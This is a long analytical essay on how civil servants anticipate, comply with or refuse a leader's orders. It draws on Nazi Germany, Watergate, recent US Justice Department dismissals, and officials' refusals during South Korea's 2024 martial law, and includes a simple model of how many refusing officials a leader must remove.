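Kershaw's argument depends on Hitler having rarely intervened in civilian government. In 1989 the historian Dieter Rebentisch showed that Hitler had intervened far more than scholars once thought. Kershaw accepted this, but replied that Hitler usually stepped in because a favored leader had brought him a one-sided account. This reply preserves much of the theory, because the initiative still came from below, but it also means that many subordinates received Hitler's explicit approval.

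Some of Kershaw's own examples involve more direction than the phrase suggests, because the officials went beyond their instructions rather than acting without any. Joseph Goebbels instigated the pogrom of November 1938 with Hitler's express approval. Hitler had given Greiser permission in person for one group of victims, and Greiser extended it to another.

Kershaw's idea may also be too broad. He says that people who cared little for Nazi ideology could still be working towards the Führer in an indirect sense, such as a businessman who cast doubt on a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry to ruin him, or a citizen who settled a quarrel by denouncing a neighbor to the Gestapo. They helped the regime, but they were not trying to guess what Hitler wanted. If every act that helped the regime counts, it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute the theory.

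### The April 1933 civil service law

Greiser and Forster were party leaders whose power came from Hitler. Most ministry officials had made their careers before he took office, and the regime kept the great majority of them.

The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which the government enacted on April 7, 1933, decided who could stay. Opponents of the Weimar Republic had long complained that its parties handed out government jobs to loyalists, and the title suggested a remedy for that. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* translates the main provisions. Article 1 allowed dismissals even where existing law gave no grounds for them. The articles that followed covered several groups:

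- **Article 2** dismissed officials who had joined since November 1918 without the usual qualifications.
- **Article 3** retired officials "not of Aryan descent".
- **Article 4** allowed the dismissal of anyone whose political past gave no assurance of unconditional support for the state.
- **Article 6** allowed forced retirement to simplify the administration.

President Hindenburg insisted on exemptions for people who had entered state service before August 1914, fought at the front or lost a father or son in the First World War. The government revoked the exemptions after he died in August 1934. The *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* (1933), as translated in German History in Documents and Images, gave the dismissed no right of appeal and denied pensions to those removed under Articles 3 and 4 if they had served less than ten years.

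In Prussia's justice administration, the state used the law to remove 420 of 6,560 judges, prosecutors and ministry officials, or about 6%. It dismissed 128 as Jews and 100 as politically unreliable, and retired the other 192 to simplify the administration. The share may have differed in other branches.

Officials who remained had a new reason to show enthusiasm. Under Article 4, they were judged on whether they would support the state unconditionally in the future, and carrying out orders correctly was weak proof of that. The law also gave a legal basis to earlier removals by local party members, who had driven many municipal officials from their posts in February and March. Willikens would later promise officials the same kind of legal approval after the fact.

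### Ministries that adapted on their own

Historians use the term self-coordination for the way people and institutions voluntarily adapted to Nazi rule. The usual explanation for why civil servants did so is that they were Nazis or held conservative views close to Nazism. In *'Self-Coordination' and Its Origins*, O'Byrne questions this explanation by using cabinet minutes to trace what individual officials did.

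One such official was Franz Schlegelberger, state secretary in the German justice ministry in March 1933, who in 1941 would reassure the country's senior jurists about the killing of patients. On March 7, 1933, Hitler told the cabinet that he wanted to execute the man accused of setting fire to the Reichstag, although arson then carried only a prison sentence. Schlegelberger protested that nobody could be punished under a law passed after the act. On March 21 he brought the cabinet one decree that punished harming the government's reputation and another that set up special courts. On March 24 he presented the bill that made the execution possible.

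Johannes Krohn of the labor ministry made a similar shift. Nazi gangs had been entering factories and throwing out members of the works councils, the elected bodies that represented employees. Krohn drafted rules under which state authorities would remove "hostile" members in an orderly way. O'Byrne thinks both men were partly defending their ministries, because party organizations were trying to take over their work. An official with that motive may write a repressive rule to keep a rival office from writing it.

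When Schlegelberger changed his mind about the execution, he was closer to obeying Hitler than to anticipating him, since Hitler had made a clear demand. O'Byrne dates the more voluntary phase from around the end of March, when pressure from the top eased and senior officials seem to have acted on their own sense of what the regime wanted. There are no diaries or letters from the time to show what they were thinking.

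### Officials in the revolution of 1918

O'Byrne's best evidence against a purely ideological explanation comes from fifteen years earlier, when the civil service helped build a democracy that many of its members disliked. In September 1918 Germany was losing the war, and parliament's majority parties were demanding a share in government. Theodor Lewald, undersecretary in the interior office, wrote two memoranda on how to change the constitution to allow this. He submitted them a day before the Kaiser publicly backed reform.

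The parties soon proposed further changes, which Lewald and his staff turned into constitutional amendments in a single day, October 25. The amendments made the chancellor answerable to parliament and put the military under civilian control. After the Kaiser fell, Lewald helped draft the constitution of the Weimar Republic.

O'Byrne uses the sociology of organizations to explain why the same civil service adapted to both regimes. Salary, status and interesting work are enough to get staff to do what a ministry needs to survive, even if they do not believe in the government's goals. After a change of regime, survival usually depends on being useful to the new rulers.

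The Kapp Putsch of 1920 fits this explanation poorly. Right-wing putschists promised to restore the kind of monarchy that most senior officials supposedly wanted, but the officials refused to cooperate and, in O'Byrne's view, effectively saved the Republic. Officials guided by their politics, or by a habit of serving whoever was in charge, would probably have cooperated.

Legality may have made the difference. Krohn wrote after the war that Hitler's government had taken office in a way the Weimar constitution provided for, much like the other changes of government he had experienced. He was defending himself to the denazification authorities, but his point about the constitution is reasonable. The putschists had no such claim to legality. But they also faced a government that had not given up, so an official who cared only about his career had good reason to wait. A single failed coup cannot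 show which consideration mattered more.

O'Byrne may also underrate how much personal beliefs matter. In *A Cursed Inheritance*, Bondeli (2025) found that replacing police leaders associated with the old regime in Weimar Prussia reduced the electoral success of antidemocratic groups. Police chiefs probably have more freedom to act on their politics than officials who draft legislation.

### Capable administration under two regimes

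If civil servants tend to adapt to whoever governs, a more capable civil service should serve a bad government better as well as a good one. Heldring (2025), in *The Cost of State-Building*, tested this using the old borders of Prussia, which had developed stronger local administration than other German states before it unified the country in 1871. Among 525 municipalities within 50 kilometers of those borders, the formerly Prussian ones deported 36% more Jews than the others, after adjusting for the size of the Jewish population in 1939.

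Even when the same train stopped on both sides of the old border, municipalities on the Prussian side deported local Jews more effectively, so differences between the trains or the central officials who scheduled them do not explain this result. Prussian municipalities were also better at ordinary work such as building roads and collecting trash, by the same margin before and after 1933. They had no more antisemitic violence than their neighbors before the Nazis took power, which suggests that administrative capacity mattered more than local hatred.

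An earlier version of the study, *Bureaucracy as a Tool for Politicians* (Heldring, 2023), reported less violence against Jews in formerly Prussian areas during the Weimar years. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* (2022) concluded that capable local governments had been better at both protecting and persecuting Jews. The 2025 version of the study finds no effect on violence before 1933. The evidence therefore supports the claim that capable administrations provided services well under both the Weimar and Nazi regimes and deported people more effectively under the Nazis, but not that they protected Jews better in the Weimar years.

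The deportations after 1941 followed central orders, so most of this evidence is about obedience. But some local officials did more than the orders required or acted before they came. In Leipzig, city staff went through the Gestapo's list and added names they thought were missing. Between 1933 and 1941, small deportations often took place on local initiative. Heldring measured how zealous district administrators had been before the central order and found that the Prussian effect was concentrated under the more zealous ones. Capable staff seem to have done the most harm under superiors who were already going further than the government required.

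Not every official went along. Friedrich Lehmann, who headed Frankfurt's finance department, got Jews taken off transports and hid a Jewish woman in his house in 1944. Heldring's study cannot show whether officials would have done the same work without legal cover, because the regime took great care to legalize its repression inside Germany before carrying it out.

### Snyder's "anticipatory obedience"

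In the United States, people usually discuss these ideas as "anticipatory obedience", a term the historian Timothy Snyder popularized. The first lesson of his book *On Tyranny* (2017) is not to obey in advance. Snyder argues that people who adapt early show a new ruler how much the public will accept. On this view, people who take a step unasked both help a leader and show that the step is possible, which the leader may have doubted.

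Protect Democracy's *What is anticipatory obedience?* (2026), an explainer from a US nonprofit, links the idea closely to fear. When an autocrat punishes one critic, others go quiet before anyone threatens them, which leaves courts and the media with less support when they try to check the autocrat. The explainer recommends collective action. If the whole legal profession defends one law firm, for instance, attacking that firm becomes much riskier.

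The phrase "obeying in advance" spread widely in October 2024, when many critics applied it to Jeff Bezos, the owner of the Washington Post, for stopping the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate. Bezos answered that endorsements make newspapers look biased and do not change elections. Nobody disputed what he had done, only why, and critics who used the phrase were assuming a motive. The same phrase can be applied to an owner who is frightened, one who is prudently protecting his other businesses, or one who sincerely thinks newspapers should stop endorsing candidates.

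The label is even harder to apply to civil servants, because anticipating what a government wants is part of their job. Voters expect an elected government's program to get under way, and a good ministry prepares options before the minister asks for them. In his memoranda of September 1918, Lewald tried to anticipate what Germany's next rulers would want, and the memoranda helped to create a parliamentary democracy. Acting early is wrong only when officials are helping with something wrong, such as removing the checks on a leader.

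An official's motives can be unclear even when the official has plainly gone too far. In January 2025, after President Trump ordered an end to federal diversity programs, the US Air Force pulled training videos about the Tuskegee Airmen, Black pilots who fought in the Second World War. It restored them within days. A Republican senator called the removal malicious compliance, meaning that somebody had applied the order absurdly to discredit it. Officials could equally have removed the videos out of enthusiasm or fear of doing too little.

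An official's motive determines what would help. Support from colleagues made Brazilian officials more willing to resist openly, and it may also help someone who complies out of fear, but it will do little to restrain an official who agrees with the leader.

### What an approval rule cannot reach

A rule that requires ten people to consent lets any one of them stop an action. But when one official can carry out the action alone, a single volunteer is enough, even if all the others stay quiet. Suppose a leader wants a list of opponents to detain, and any of 100 officials could compile it. If each has only a 5% chance of volunteering and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%.

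Approval rules also take effect late. By the time anyone asks for a signature, a volunteer may have compiled the list of people to detain, found a statute that seems to fit and drafted the legal memo. The human approver receives a finished proposal, perhaps from a junior office with no visible connection to the leader. If the law requires consent for every detention, the approver can still block it. But officials can help the leader in many ways that need nobody's consent, such as dropping an investigation into an ally or leaving an opposition group's permit application unanswered.

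Such help is also harder to trace to the leader. The groups suing over the US boat strikes can at least demand a legal opinion and ask who read it. If a president has only complained on television, a court or a journalist will find no instruction, and the president can truthfully deny having given one. If the audit of the newspaper causes a scandal, the president can condemn the official responsible.

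An official who acts without an order is more exposed, because auditors have a file with the official's name and a date on it, and the official cannot plead superior orders in court. That risk should deter some volunteers, but fewer if they expect the leader to legalize their work afterward, as Willikens promised.

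## Dismissing officials until one complies

A leader sometimes needs a signature that only one office can supply, even if people elsewhere in the government would volunteer to sign. If the officeholder refuses, the leader may be able to appoint somebody else. Sequential dismissal means removing officials who refuse, one after another, until a successor complies. Refusals therefore offer protection only to the extent that further dismissals would do the leader too much harm or take too long.

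### How many removals it takes

Suppose each candidate for a post refuses a certain order with probability *r*, and let *E* be the expected number of people the leader removes before one complies. If the first candidate complies, the leader removes nobody. If the first refuses, the leader removes that person and faces the same problem again, so the expected total is 1 + *E*. This gives *E* = *r*(1 + *E*), or *E* = *r*/(1 − *r*).

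If 80% of candidates would refuse, the leader should expect to remove four people for each post before finding one who complies. If 20% would refuse, the leader should expect only one removal for every four posts. Filling ten posts would therefore take about 40 removals at 80%, but only 2.5 at 20%. The public might hardly notice two or three removals, but 40 would look like a purge.

Ten independent approvers who each have a 30% chance of refusing would block an order 97% of the time if one refusal were final. If the leader can replace whoever refuses, getting all ten signatures takes about 4.3 removals on average.

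The formula assumes that candidates decide independently, that the leader never runs out of them, and that the tenth removal is no more difficult or damaging for the leader than the first. Each assumption can fail, with different results.

When one refusal is enough to block an order for good, a panel is a weaker safeguard if its members all rely on the same legal opinion. The reverse is true when the leader can keep replacing officials who refuse, because if candidates decide independently, one of them eventually complies. Candidates who all recognize the same signal that an order is illegal, such as a clear court ruling, will all refuse. If each candidate had a 30% chance of refusing, a leader with unlimited replacements would always succeed against independent candidates but would fail 30% of the time against candidates who all decided alike. In practice, leaders also choose successors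 they expect to comply, so the chance of refusal probably falls after the first removal.

A short list of eligible people helps if most of them would refuse. With three candidates, all three refuse about half the time if the refusal rate is 80%, but less than 1% of the time if it is 20%.

Political backlash can matter even more. Suppose each removal has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that ends the plan. If each official refuses with probability *r*, the chance *S* of filling one post with someone who complies satisfies *S* = (1 − *r*) + 0.9*rS*, and the chance of filling ten posts is *S*^10.

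| Chance that each candidate refuses | Expected removals for one post | Expected removals for ten posts | Chance of filling all ten if each removal has a 10% chance of ending the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.5 | 78% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 4.3 | 66% |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 39% |
| 80% | 4 | 40 | 3% |

The results in the last two columns depend on the leader having many posts to fill. A leader who needs only one signature would still succeed 71% of the time with an 80% refusal rate and the same risk of scandal.

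### Richardson, Ruckelshaus and Bork

In the best-known American case, which journalists soon called the Saturday Night Massacre, two officials left office before a third obeyed President Richard Nixon's order. Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in, had subpoenaed Nixon's recordings of White House conversations, and an appeals court had upheld the subpoena. On Saturday, October 20, 1973, Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and accounts differ over whether he resigned or Nixon fired him. Solicitor General Robert Bork, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, dismissed Cox the same day.

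Bork later said he had thought the order was valid. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had promised congressional committees not to interfere with the investigation, but Bork had not. According to The Daily Beast, Bork meant to resign as well, but Richardson urged him to stay and carry out the order. Richardson feared that the White House would otherwise send one of its own lawyers to run the department and fire Cox.

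Richardson, who had refused on principle, helped to persuade Bork to comply. His reasoning was sensible, since Bork kept the department running and another special prosecutor took over the investigation. But almost any official who would rather not refuse can reason the same way. If each official expects the next in line to comply, refusing seems to achieve nothing except the loss of a decent official.

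Bork's motives are hard to settle. He wrote in his memoirs that Nixon promised him the next seat on the Supreme Court. When President Reagan nominated him to that court in 1987, the U.S. Department of Justice prepared a short account for the public, *Robert Bork's Role in the "Saturday Night Massacre"* (1987). According to a covering note, a longer chronology that referred to conflicting accounts should stay internal.

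Bork's letter to Cox looked lawful. In it, Bork cited the statute and the regulation that made him acting attorney general, and said he was acting on the President's instructions. But another regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties", and the government admitted there had been none. Three days later Bork revoked that regulation, and within three weeks the department issued a nearly identical one. On November 14, in *Nader v. Bork*, federal judge Gesell (1973) ruled that the dismissal had been illegal and called the revocation "simply a ruse".

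The ruling did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked for his job back and was returning to Harvard. Gesell also did not want to disrupt the work of the new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski.

The public reaction did more damage to Nixon than the court did. Western Union reported a record 71,000 telegrams to Washington in 36 hours, and members of Congress introduced at least 22 impeachment resolutions. Within a week, a poll found slightly more Americans for impeachment than against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Take the Watergate Label Off Bork* recalls that Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, called the reaction a "firestorm". The reaction forced Nixon to accept Jaworski. The new regulation also required the President to find a consensus among congressional leaders before removing the prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

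The two refusals did not save Cox's job, but they probably made the scandal much worse. A president who fires an investigator can claim he had good reasons, but that is harder to believe when his two most senior law officers have given up their jobs rather than do it. Nobody can say how the public would have reacted if Richardson had signed the letter.

### Replacing an official within hours

The next president to face such a refusal, Donald Trump, overcame it even faster. In January 2017, Sally Yates, a deputy attorney general from the Obama administration, was acting attorney general while Trump's nominee awaited Senate confirmation. On Friday, January 27, Trump barred people from seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. On Monday, Yates told the Justice Department's lawyers not to defend the order in court because she was not convinced it was lawful. Trump dismissed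 her that evening and replaced her with Dana Boente, a US attorney in Virginia, who withdrew her instruction the same night.

Yates had refused to defend the order even though the Office of Legal Counsel had approved it. She thought the office's review had been too narrow because it had not considered what Trump and his advisers had said about the order's purpose. Her critics argued that she should have resigned instead of using her position to obstruct a policy that the department's lawyers had cleared. Both sides could cite later events. A federal judge suspended the order on February 3 and the administration replaced it, but in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a third version by five votes to four.

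Trump could replace Yates so quickly because Boente needed no new Senate vote. The president normally needs the Senate's consent to fill the most senior posts, which can take months. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the president can usually fill such a post for up to 210 days with one of three kinds of people:

- the departing official's first assistant
- an official whom the Senate has already confirmed for another post
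- a senior employee who has worked at the agency for at least 90 days of the past year

Suppose a leader has to remove four officials before finding one who complies. Replacing them takes four days if each successor can be installed in a day, but two years if each needs six months to win Senate confirmation. Confirmation hearings also let senators question every nominee about the order the previous official refused.

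The Act's wording might slow a president down. It applies when an official "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers disagree about whether a dismissal counts. A president can avoid that dispute by pressing the official to resign.

Temporary appointments make it faster to find someone who complies, but they do not guarantee that any particular person will. Yates was an acting official when she refused, and so were several others who later refused Trump's orders, even though acting officials have no secure claim to the post and may hope to keep it.

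### A threat to resign together

After losing the 2020 election, Trump wanted the Justice Department to support his claims of fraud. He found an official who would comply, but he still dropped the plan. That official, Jeffrey Clark, was temporarily running the department's civil division. He drafted a letter telling Georgia's leaders that the department had significant concerns about the result and urging them to call the legislature into session. Acting Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen and his acting deputy, Richard Donoghue, refused to sign it. The department had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome.

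On January 3, 2021, Clark told Rosen that he would take over Rosen's job. Donoghue called the department's other senior leaders and asked what they would do if that happened, and they said they would resign. That evening Rosen, Donoghue and Steven Engel, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, spent more than two hours in the Oval Office with Trump, Clark and several White House lawyers. They told Trump that if he appointed Clark, the department's leaders would resign immediately and hundreds of prosecutors might follow. Trump decided to keep Rosen.

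Most of this account comes from sworn testimony by the officials who opposed the plan. Clark denied devising a plan to oust Rosen and said he had a candid discussion of options with the president.

The plan should have succeeded easily under the removal formula, because Trump had to dismiss only one person to get Clark's signature. The joint threat worked by making the consequences of that dismissal worse.

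Suppose a plan is worth 10 units to a president, each departure does 2 units of harm, and each candidate has an 80% chance of refusing. Before every attempt, the president can expect four more departures. Those would do 8 units of harm, less than the plan is worth, so trying again looks worthwhile. Earlier departures don't change this calculation, because their harm is already done. If seven people leave one at a time, the president ends up with 14 units of harm over a plan worth 10. But if the same seven say beforehand that they will leave together, the president can weigh all 14 units while it is still possible to back out.

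A successful threat to resign together also keeps the officials in their jobs, where they can resist the next order, while officials who resign one at a time are already gone. Mass resignations would also have made Clark's signature less useful. The letter was valuable because it would have seemed to speak for the whole department, and few people in Georgia would have believed that if the department's leaders had just quit over it.

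Joint threats to resign need unusual conditions, though. The officials had a few hours' warning, knew one another well enough to ask about resigning, and could make the threat credible. The White House counsel also opposed the plan, so the threat was not the only pressure on Trump. He also had only 17 days left in office, too few to rebuild a department. A president at the start of a term might welcome the vacancies. Officials could also use the same tactic to block a lawful policy they disliked, so the legitimacy of a joint threat depends on the reasons for it.

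### Seven departures over the Adams case

In February 2025 Justice Department lawyers left separately instead, and the department had the signature it wanted within four days. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had charged Eric Adams, New York City's mayor, with bribery and other offenses, which Adams denied. The events ran as follows:

1. On February 10 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered the Manhattan office to drop the charges in a way that would let the department bring them again.
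2. On February 13 Danielle Sassoon, the office's acting head, resigned. She wrote that Adams's lawyers had proposed what amounted to a trade, in which Adams would help with immigration enforcement if the case went away.
3. Bove moved the case to the Public Integrity Section, the department's anticorruption unit in Washington. Five officials there and in the criminal division above it resigned.
4. On February 14 Hagan Scotten, the lead prosecutor in Manhattan, resigned as well.
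5. The same day Bove told the section's remaining lawyers to find someone to sign. Edward Sullivan, a veteran prosecutor, agreed, reportedly to save his colleagues from dismissal.

Bove denied any trade and accused Sassoon of insubordination. He wrote in his order that the department had not assessed the strength of the evidence. He argued that the case was distracting the mayor from dealing with illegal immigration and violent crime, and that it had been brought too close to an election. An elected administration has wide authority to decide which cases to pursue, so dropping a case is less obviously an abuse than inventing one.

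Seven people left before one signed, a refusal rate of about 88%. The figure is rough because Bove did not present the motion to each of them in turn. Few groups of officials are likely to refuse more often, yet these refusals delayed the motion by less than a week. Bove also put pressure on the section as a group. If everyone's job was at risk, a lawyer could sign out of solidarity, to protect the others.

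The resignations seem to have mattered more in court. In April 2025 Judge Dale Ho dismissed the case because a judge cannot force the government to prosecute. But he dismissed it permanently, so that the department could not pressure the mayor by threatening new charges, and wrote that everything about the request "smacks of a bargain". Sassoon's and Scotten's letters had given the public and the judge a detailed account of a decision that might otherwise have seemed routine.

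### Prosecutors replaced in Virginia and Florida

Replacing one prosecutor in Virginia led to two indictments within three weeks. Erik Siebert, the interim US attorney for eastern Virginia, left on September 19, 2025. Several news organizations reported that the administration had pressed him to charge Letitia James, New York's attorney general, with mortgage fraud, that his office had found too little evidence, and that he also doubted the case against James Comey, a former FBI director. But Trump said he had fired Siebert for having the support of Virginia's two Democratic senators. On September 20, Trump publicly urged Attorney General Pam Bondi to act against Comey and James.

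Bondi then appointed Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had never been a prosecutor. Within days, Halligan obtained an indictment of Comey for lying to Congress, shortly before the deadline for bringing the charge. James was indicted on October 9. Comey and James both pleaded not guilty.

On November 24 Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both indictments because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. Under federal law, an attorney general can fill a vacant US attorney's post for 120 days, after which the district's judges choose who serves until the Senate confirms someone. Siebert had already used up the 120 days. The government argued that every new interim appointee starts a new 120-day period, which would let an attorney general keep replacing interim prosecutors indefinitely without involving the Senate or the judges. Currie rejected that argument, and the department appealed. She did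 not decide why Siebert had lost his job or whether the prosecutions were vindictive.

A leader gains little from finding an official who complies if a court then voids everything that official signs. Currie's ruling canceled what the replacement had done in office, and by then the deadline for charging Comey had passed. Gesell's 1973 ruling had less effect. He declared Cox's dismissal illegal, but Cox stayed out and somebody else continued the investigation.

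The department also needed a grand jury to approve the charges. In December 2025 it asked two new grand juries, one after the other, to indict James again, and both declined. Trying a second grand jury is similar to replacing an official who refuses, except that prosecutors cannot choose jurors for their loyalty.

An investigation in Miami stalled even after the Justice Department changed prosecutors. The US attorney's office there had been examining whether former law enforcement and intelligence officials conspired against Trump. Associated Press' *2 Justice Department officials resign* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a lead prosecutor on the team investigating John Brennan, a former CIA director, was replaced after questioning the strength of the case. Joseph diGenova took over soon afterward but resigned in September without charging anyone. Jason Reding Quiñones, the US attorney, also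 resigned on November 6.

People familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that officials in Washington had been frustrated with how Quiñones managed the office. In public, Attorney General Todd Blanche thanked him for his leadership, and Quiñones said he was leaving with "immense pride". The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the first prosecutor's doubts led to the change. A willing successor cannot supply missing evidence, and each change of staff takes time. By then the department had lost several other leaders, and *DOJ departures mount after Trump's midterm losses* (Deese, 2026) notes growing questions about its reliance on acting officials.

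### Immigration judges who granted bond

Immigration judges decide whether the government can deport people, but they are Justice Department employees without the lifetime tenure that protects federal judges. The department has removed more than 100 of them since Trump returned to office, some after disputes over whether detained immigrants could ask for release on bond.

The administration told immigration judges to deny bond hearings to people who had entered the country illegally, and federal courts disagreed. Documented's *'Is Bond Now Being Granted?'* describes a memo about this from Teresa Riley, who led the immigration courts. Greg Chen of the American Immigration Lawyers Association said the memo essentially told judges to disregard a federal court order. Riley's agency declined to comment on litigation. In Manhattan, the two judges who handled most of the city's detained cases began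 to rule in opposite ways. Most of Milgram's participants stopped when two experimenters disagreed, but these judges had to rule, and the administration could fire them while the federal courts could not.

Karen Donoso Stevens, a longtime immigration judge, says that supervisors ordered her to reverse her own decisions and urged her to hold "sham bond hearings". The Washington Post published her account on October 25, 2026, and Yemi summarizes it and the Post's later reporting in *Trump DOJ officials bail after fired judge blows the whistle*. In November 2025, Riley allegedly emailed her, telling her to defend legal decisions that Riley disagreed with. Donoso Stevens says that two months later a supervisor, Robert Lundberg, took her out of the courtroom during a hearing, and she lost her rank. The Justice Department fired her in May 2026.

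Riley stepped down days after the Post's story and became a temporary appeals judge within the department. Lundberg left the immigration courts on November 28 for another job in the department. The department says both moved voluntarily. It also said the story contained misleading statements, but did not identify any. Donoso Stevens has appealed her dismissal. Her firing and the two departures are established, but the reason she was fired is still an allegation.

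Other judges give similar accounts. In Denver, the department fired Brea Burgie after nearly seven years as a judge. Shepelsky Law's *Immigration Judge Fired After Granting a Bond Hearing*, which draws on a July 2026 report by Colorado Public Radio, says that department officials had spent months criticizing Burgie for holding bond hearings. Burgie says she was following a federal court decision. ABC News' *Ex-immigration judge sues Trump administration, alleging she was fired over whistleblowing* (2026) reports that another former judge has sued, alleging that the administration fired her for raising concerns that immigration officers had unlawfully detained a child.

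Many of the removals may have had little to do with any particular refusal. GBH News (2026) reports that the department fired three Massachusetts judges on one Friday in April 2026, two of them near the end of two-year trial periods. One received an email saying the department would not make her job permanent. But one of the three had ended the deportation case against Rümeysa Öztürk, a student whom immigration authorities had detained over pro-Palestinian advocacy. Anam Petit, a Virginia judge who had spent her earlier career defending immigrants, received her dismissal email on her second anniversary in the job (Michigan Public, 2025). A government can dismiss officials before they refuse an order if it can guess from their résumés that they will. The Nazi civil service law of 1933 similarly allowed dismissals based on officials' political pasts.

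Asylum decisions under the current administration are consistent with that kind of selection. According to a New York Times analysis summarized in The Independent's *Fired judges say Trump team purged courts and threatened disciplinary action* (2026), judges who later left or lost their posts had granted asylum in 46% of cases, those who stayed in 15%, and new judges in about 6%.

Suppose a court has 100 judges with equal caseloads. Twenty grant asylum in 46% of their cases and the other 80 in 15%, so the court's overall rate is about 21%. If the government replaces the 20 with new judges who grant asylum in 6% of their cases, the overall rate falls to about 13%, although no judge has changed how they decide. The actual differences in grant rates between these groups may partly reflect the cases each heard, because asylum claims vary by city and between detained and released applicants. More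 than a dozen judges told the Times that they felt pressure to order deportations, so some who stayed may also have changed their decisions.

New judges have been easy to find. The department lowered its requirements so it could hire "any attorney" as a temporary judge, and the Defense Department approved sending up to 600 military lawyers. By April 2026 the administration had appointed nearly 150 permanent and temporary judges. News From The States reports that an Army colonel joined the Honolulu court as a temporary judge on the same day the department fired a judge there.

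The government may not have to fill every vacancy either. WBUR (2026) reports that the number of immigration judges had fallen by 22% since the start of Trump's second term. Andrew Arthur, a retired immigration judge now at the conservative Center for Immigration Studies, said that fewer were needed because more cases now involved people in custody, and those cases take a fraction of the time. The removal formula assumes that the leader must fill every empty post, so it overstates the difficulty of removing officials when the remaining staff can do the work.

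The department has claimed very broad power to dismiss these judges. It fired Tania Nemer, a Cleveland judge, 15 days after Trump's inauguration, and she alleges that it discriminated against her because of her sex, national origin and politics. The department argued that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, allowed the firing regardless. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to dismiss the lawsuit on December 1, 2026. She wrote that under the government's argument, a president "could fire all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide", according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim* (2026).

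Naham (2026), in *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'*, notes that the ruling only lets Nemer's claims proceed to evidence gathering. Almost 22 months after officials took her off the bench in her own courtroom, Nemer still has to prove why the department fired her.

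## When officials refused in South Korea and Brazil

In January 2021, leaders of the US Justice Department stopped one letter by threatening to resign together. Officials helped stop a president who was trying to overturn an election in Brazil in 2022, and another who was trying to shut down parliament in South Korea in 2024. The Brazilian and South Korean cases are the strongest evidence against the view that needing many people's cooperation protects very little. Forethought writes that the South Korean commanders' refusal to follow orders "probably prevented a greater catastrophe".

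### Six hours in Seoul

Opponents of President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, controlled South Korea's National Assembly. They had proposed 22 impeachment motions since he took office and were trying to cut his budget. On the night of December 3, 2024, Yoon declared martial law. South Korea's constitution allows this in a war or a comparable emergency, but a majority of the Assembly's 300 members can demand that it end, so Yoon's plan depended on keeping them from voting.

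Yoon had prepared for the declaration of martial law. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that he had appointed alumni of his old high school to key posts in the military, police and intelligence service. According to The Korea Times (2025), Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun had drafted the declaration, a public address and emergency decrees, and Yoon approved the drafts after removing a night curfew.

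The law also required the cabinet to deliberate. Yoon called 11 members to his office shortly before the announcement, but several testified that he only told them his decision, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The prime minister and the relevant ministers did not sign the declaration, and Yoon later falsified the official document to hide the lapse. *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an appeals court found he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements for declaring martial law. He seems to have cared more about making the meeting look valid than about getting the ministers' advice. The troops moved without the signatures, so the requirement for ministers' consent did not stop him.

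The timeline below draws mainly on Won (2025) in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, trial testimony, and the constitutional law blog ICONnect.

| Time | Order or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television | By 10:40 the opposition calls an emergency session of the Assembly |
| 10:46 p.m. | Special forces helicopters ask to enter Seoul's airspace | Colonel Kim Moon-sang refuses, the first of three refusals |
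| 10:53 p.m. | Yoon phones Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, about arrests | Hong says he did not carry out the order |
| 11:15 p.m. to 12:14 a.m. | Yoon phones police chief Cho Ji-ho six times | Police close off the Assembly, but Cho says he did not pass on arrest orders |
| 11:40 p.m. | The helicopters reach the Assembly | Soldiers enter the grounds |
| About 12:45 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building | Assembly staff confront them with fire extinguishers |
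| 1:02 a.m. | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to end martial law | Soldiers soon begin to leave |
| 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet lifts martial law | |

The colonel who controlled the airspace refused to let the helicopters through because the units would not explain clearly what the flights were for. His refusal delayed them by about 40 minutes, roughly a quarter of the time between the declaration and the vote. Asking about a flight's purpose was an ordinary part of his job and did not require a theory of constitutional law.

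### The same people refused and complied

Cho, the police chief, testified that when Yoon first told him to control the Assembly, he answered that there were no legal grounds (Financial News, 2025). Park An-su, the army chief and Yoon's martial law commander, then issued a decree banning political activity and asked Cho to block the Assembly. *All "Martial Law Army" Leaders Get Prison Terms* (Choi, 2026, in Korean) reports that police checked the decree and then shut out everyone, including lawmakers. Some members had to climb over a wall to vote.

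Cho told investigators that he did not pass on Yoon's orders to arrest people. According to The Korea Times (2024), he also said he told his staff to refuse when the head of military counterintelligence asked for 100 investigators and the locations of 15 people. Cho was defending himself, and police had already blocked the Assembly once before they saw the decree. Even so, his account resembles Lothar Kreyssig's case in 1940. In both, an official objected that an order had no legal basis, and his superiors produced a document. Kreyssig kept refusing, but the police closed the Assembly's gates.

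Yoon gave Hong, the intelligence official, a blunter order, telling him to "round them all up" and promising his agency new investigative powers. Hong later said he realized something was wrong when he heard the list of people to arrest, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jangwon Hong*. Yoon's lawyers disputed Hong's account.

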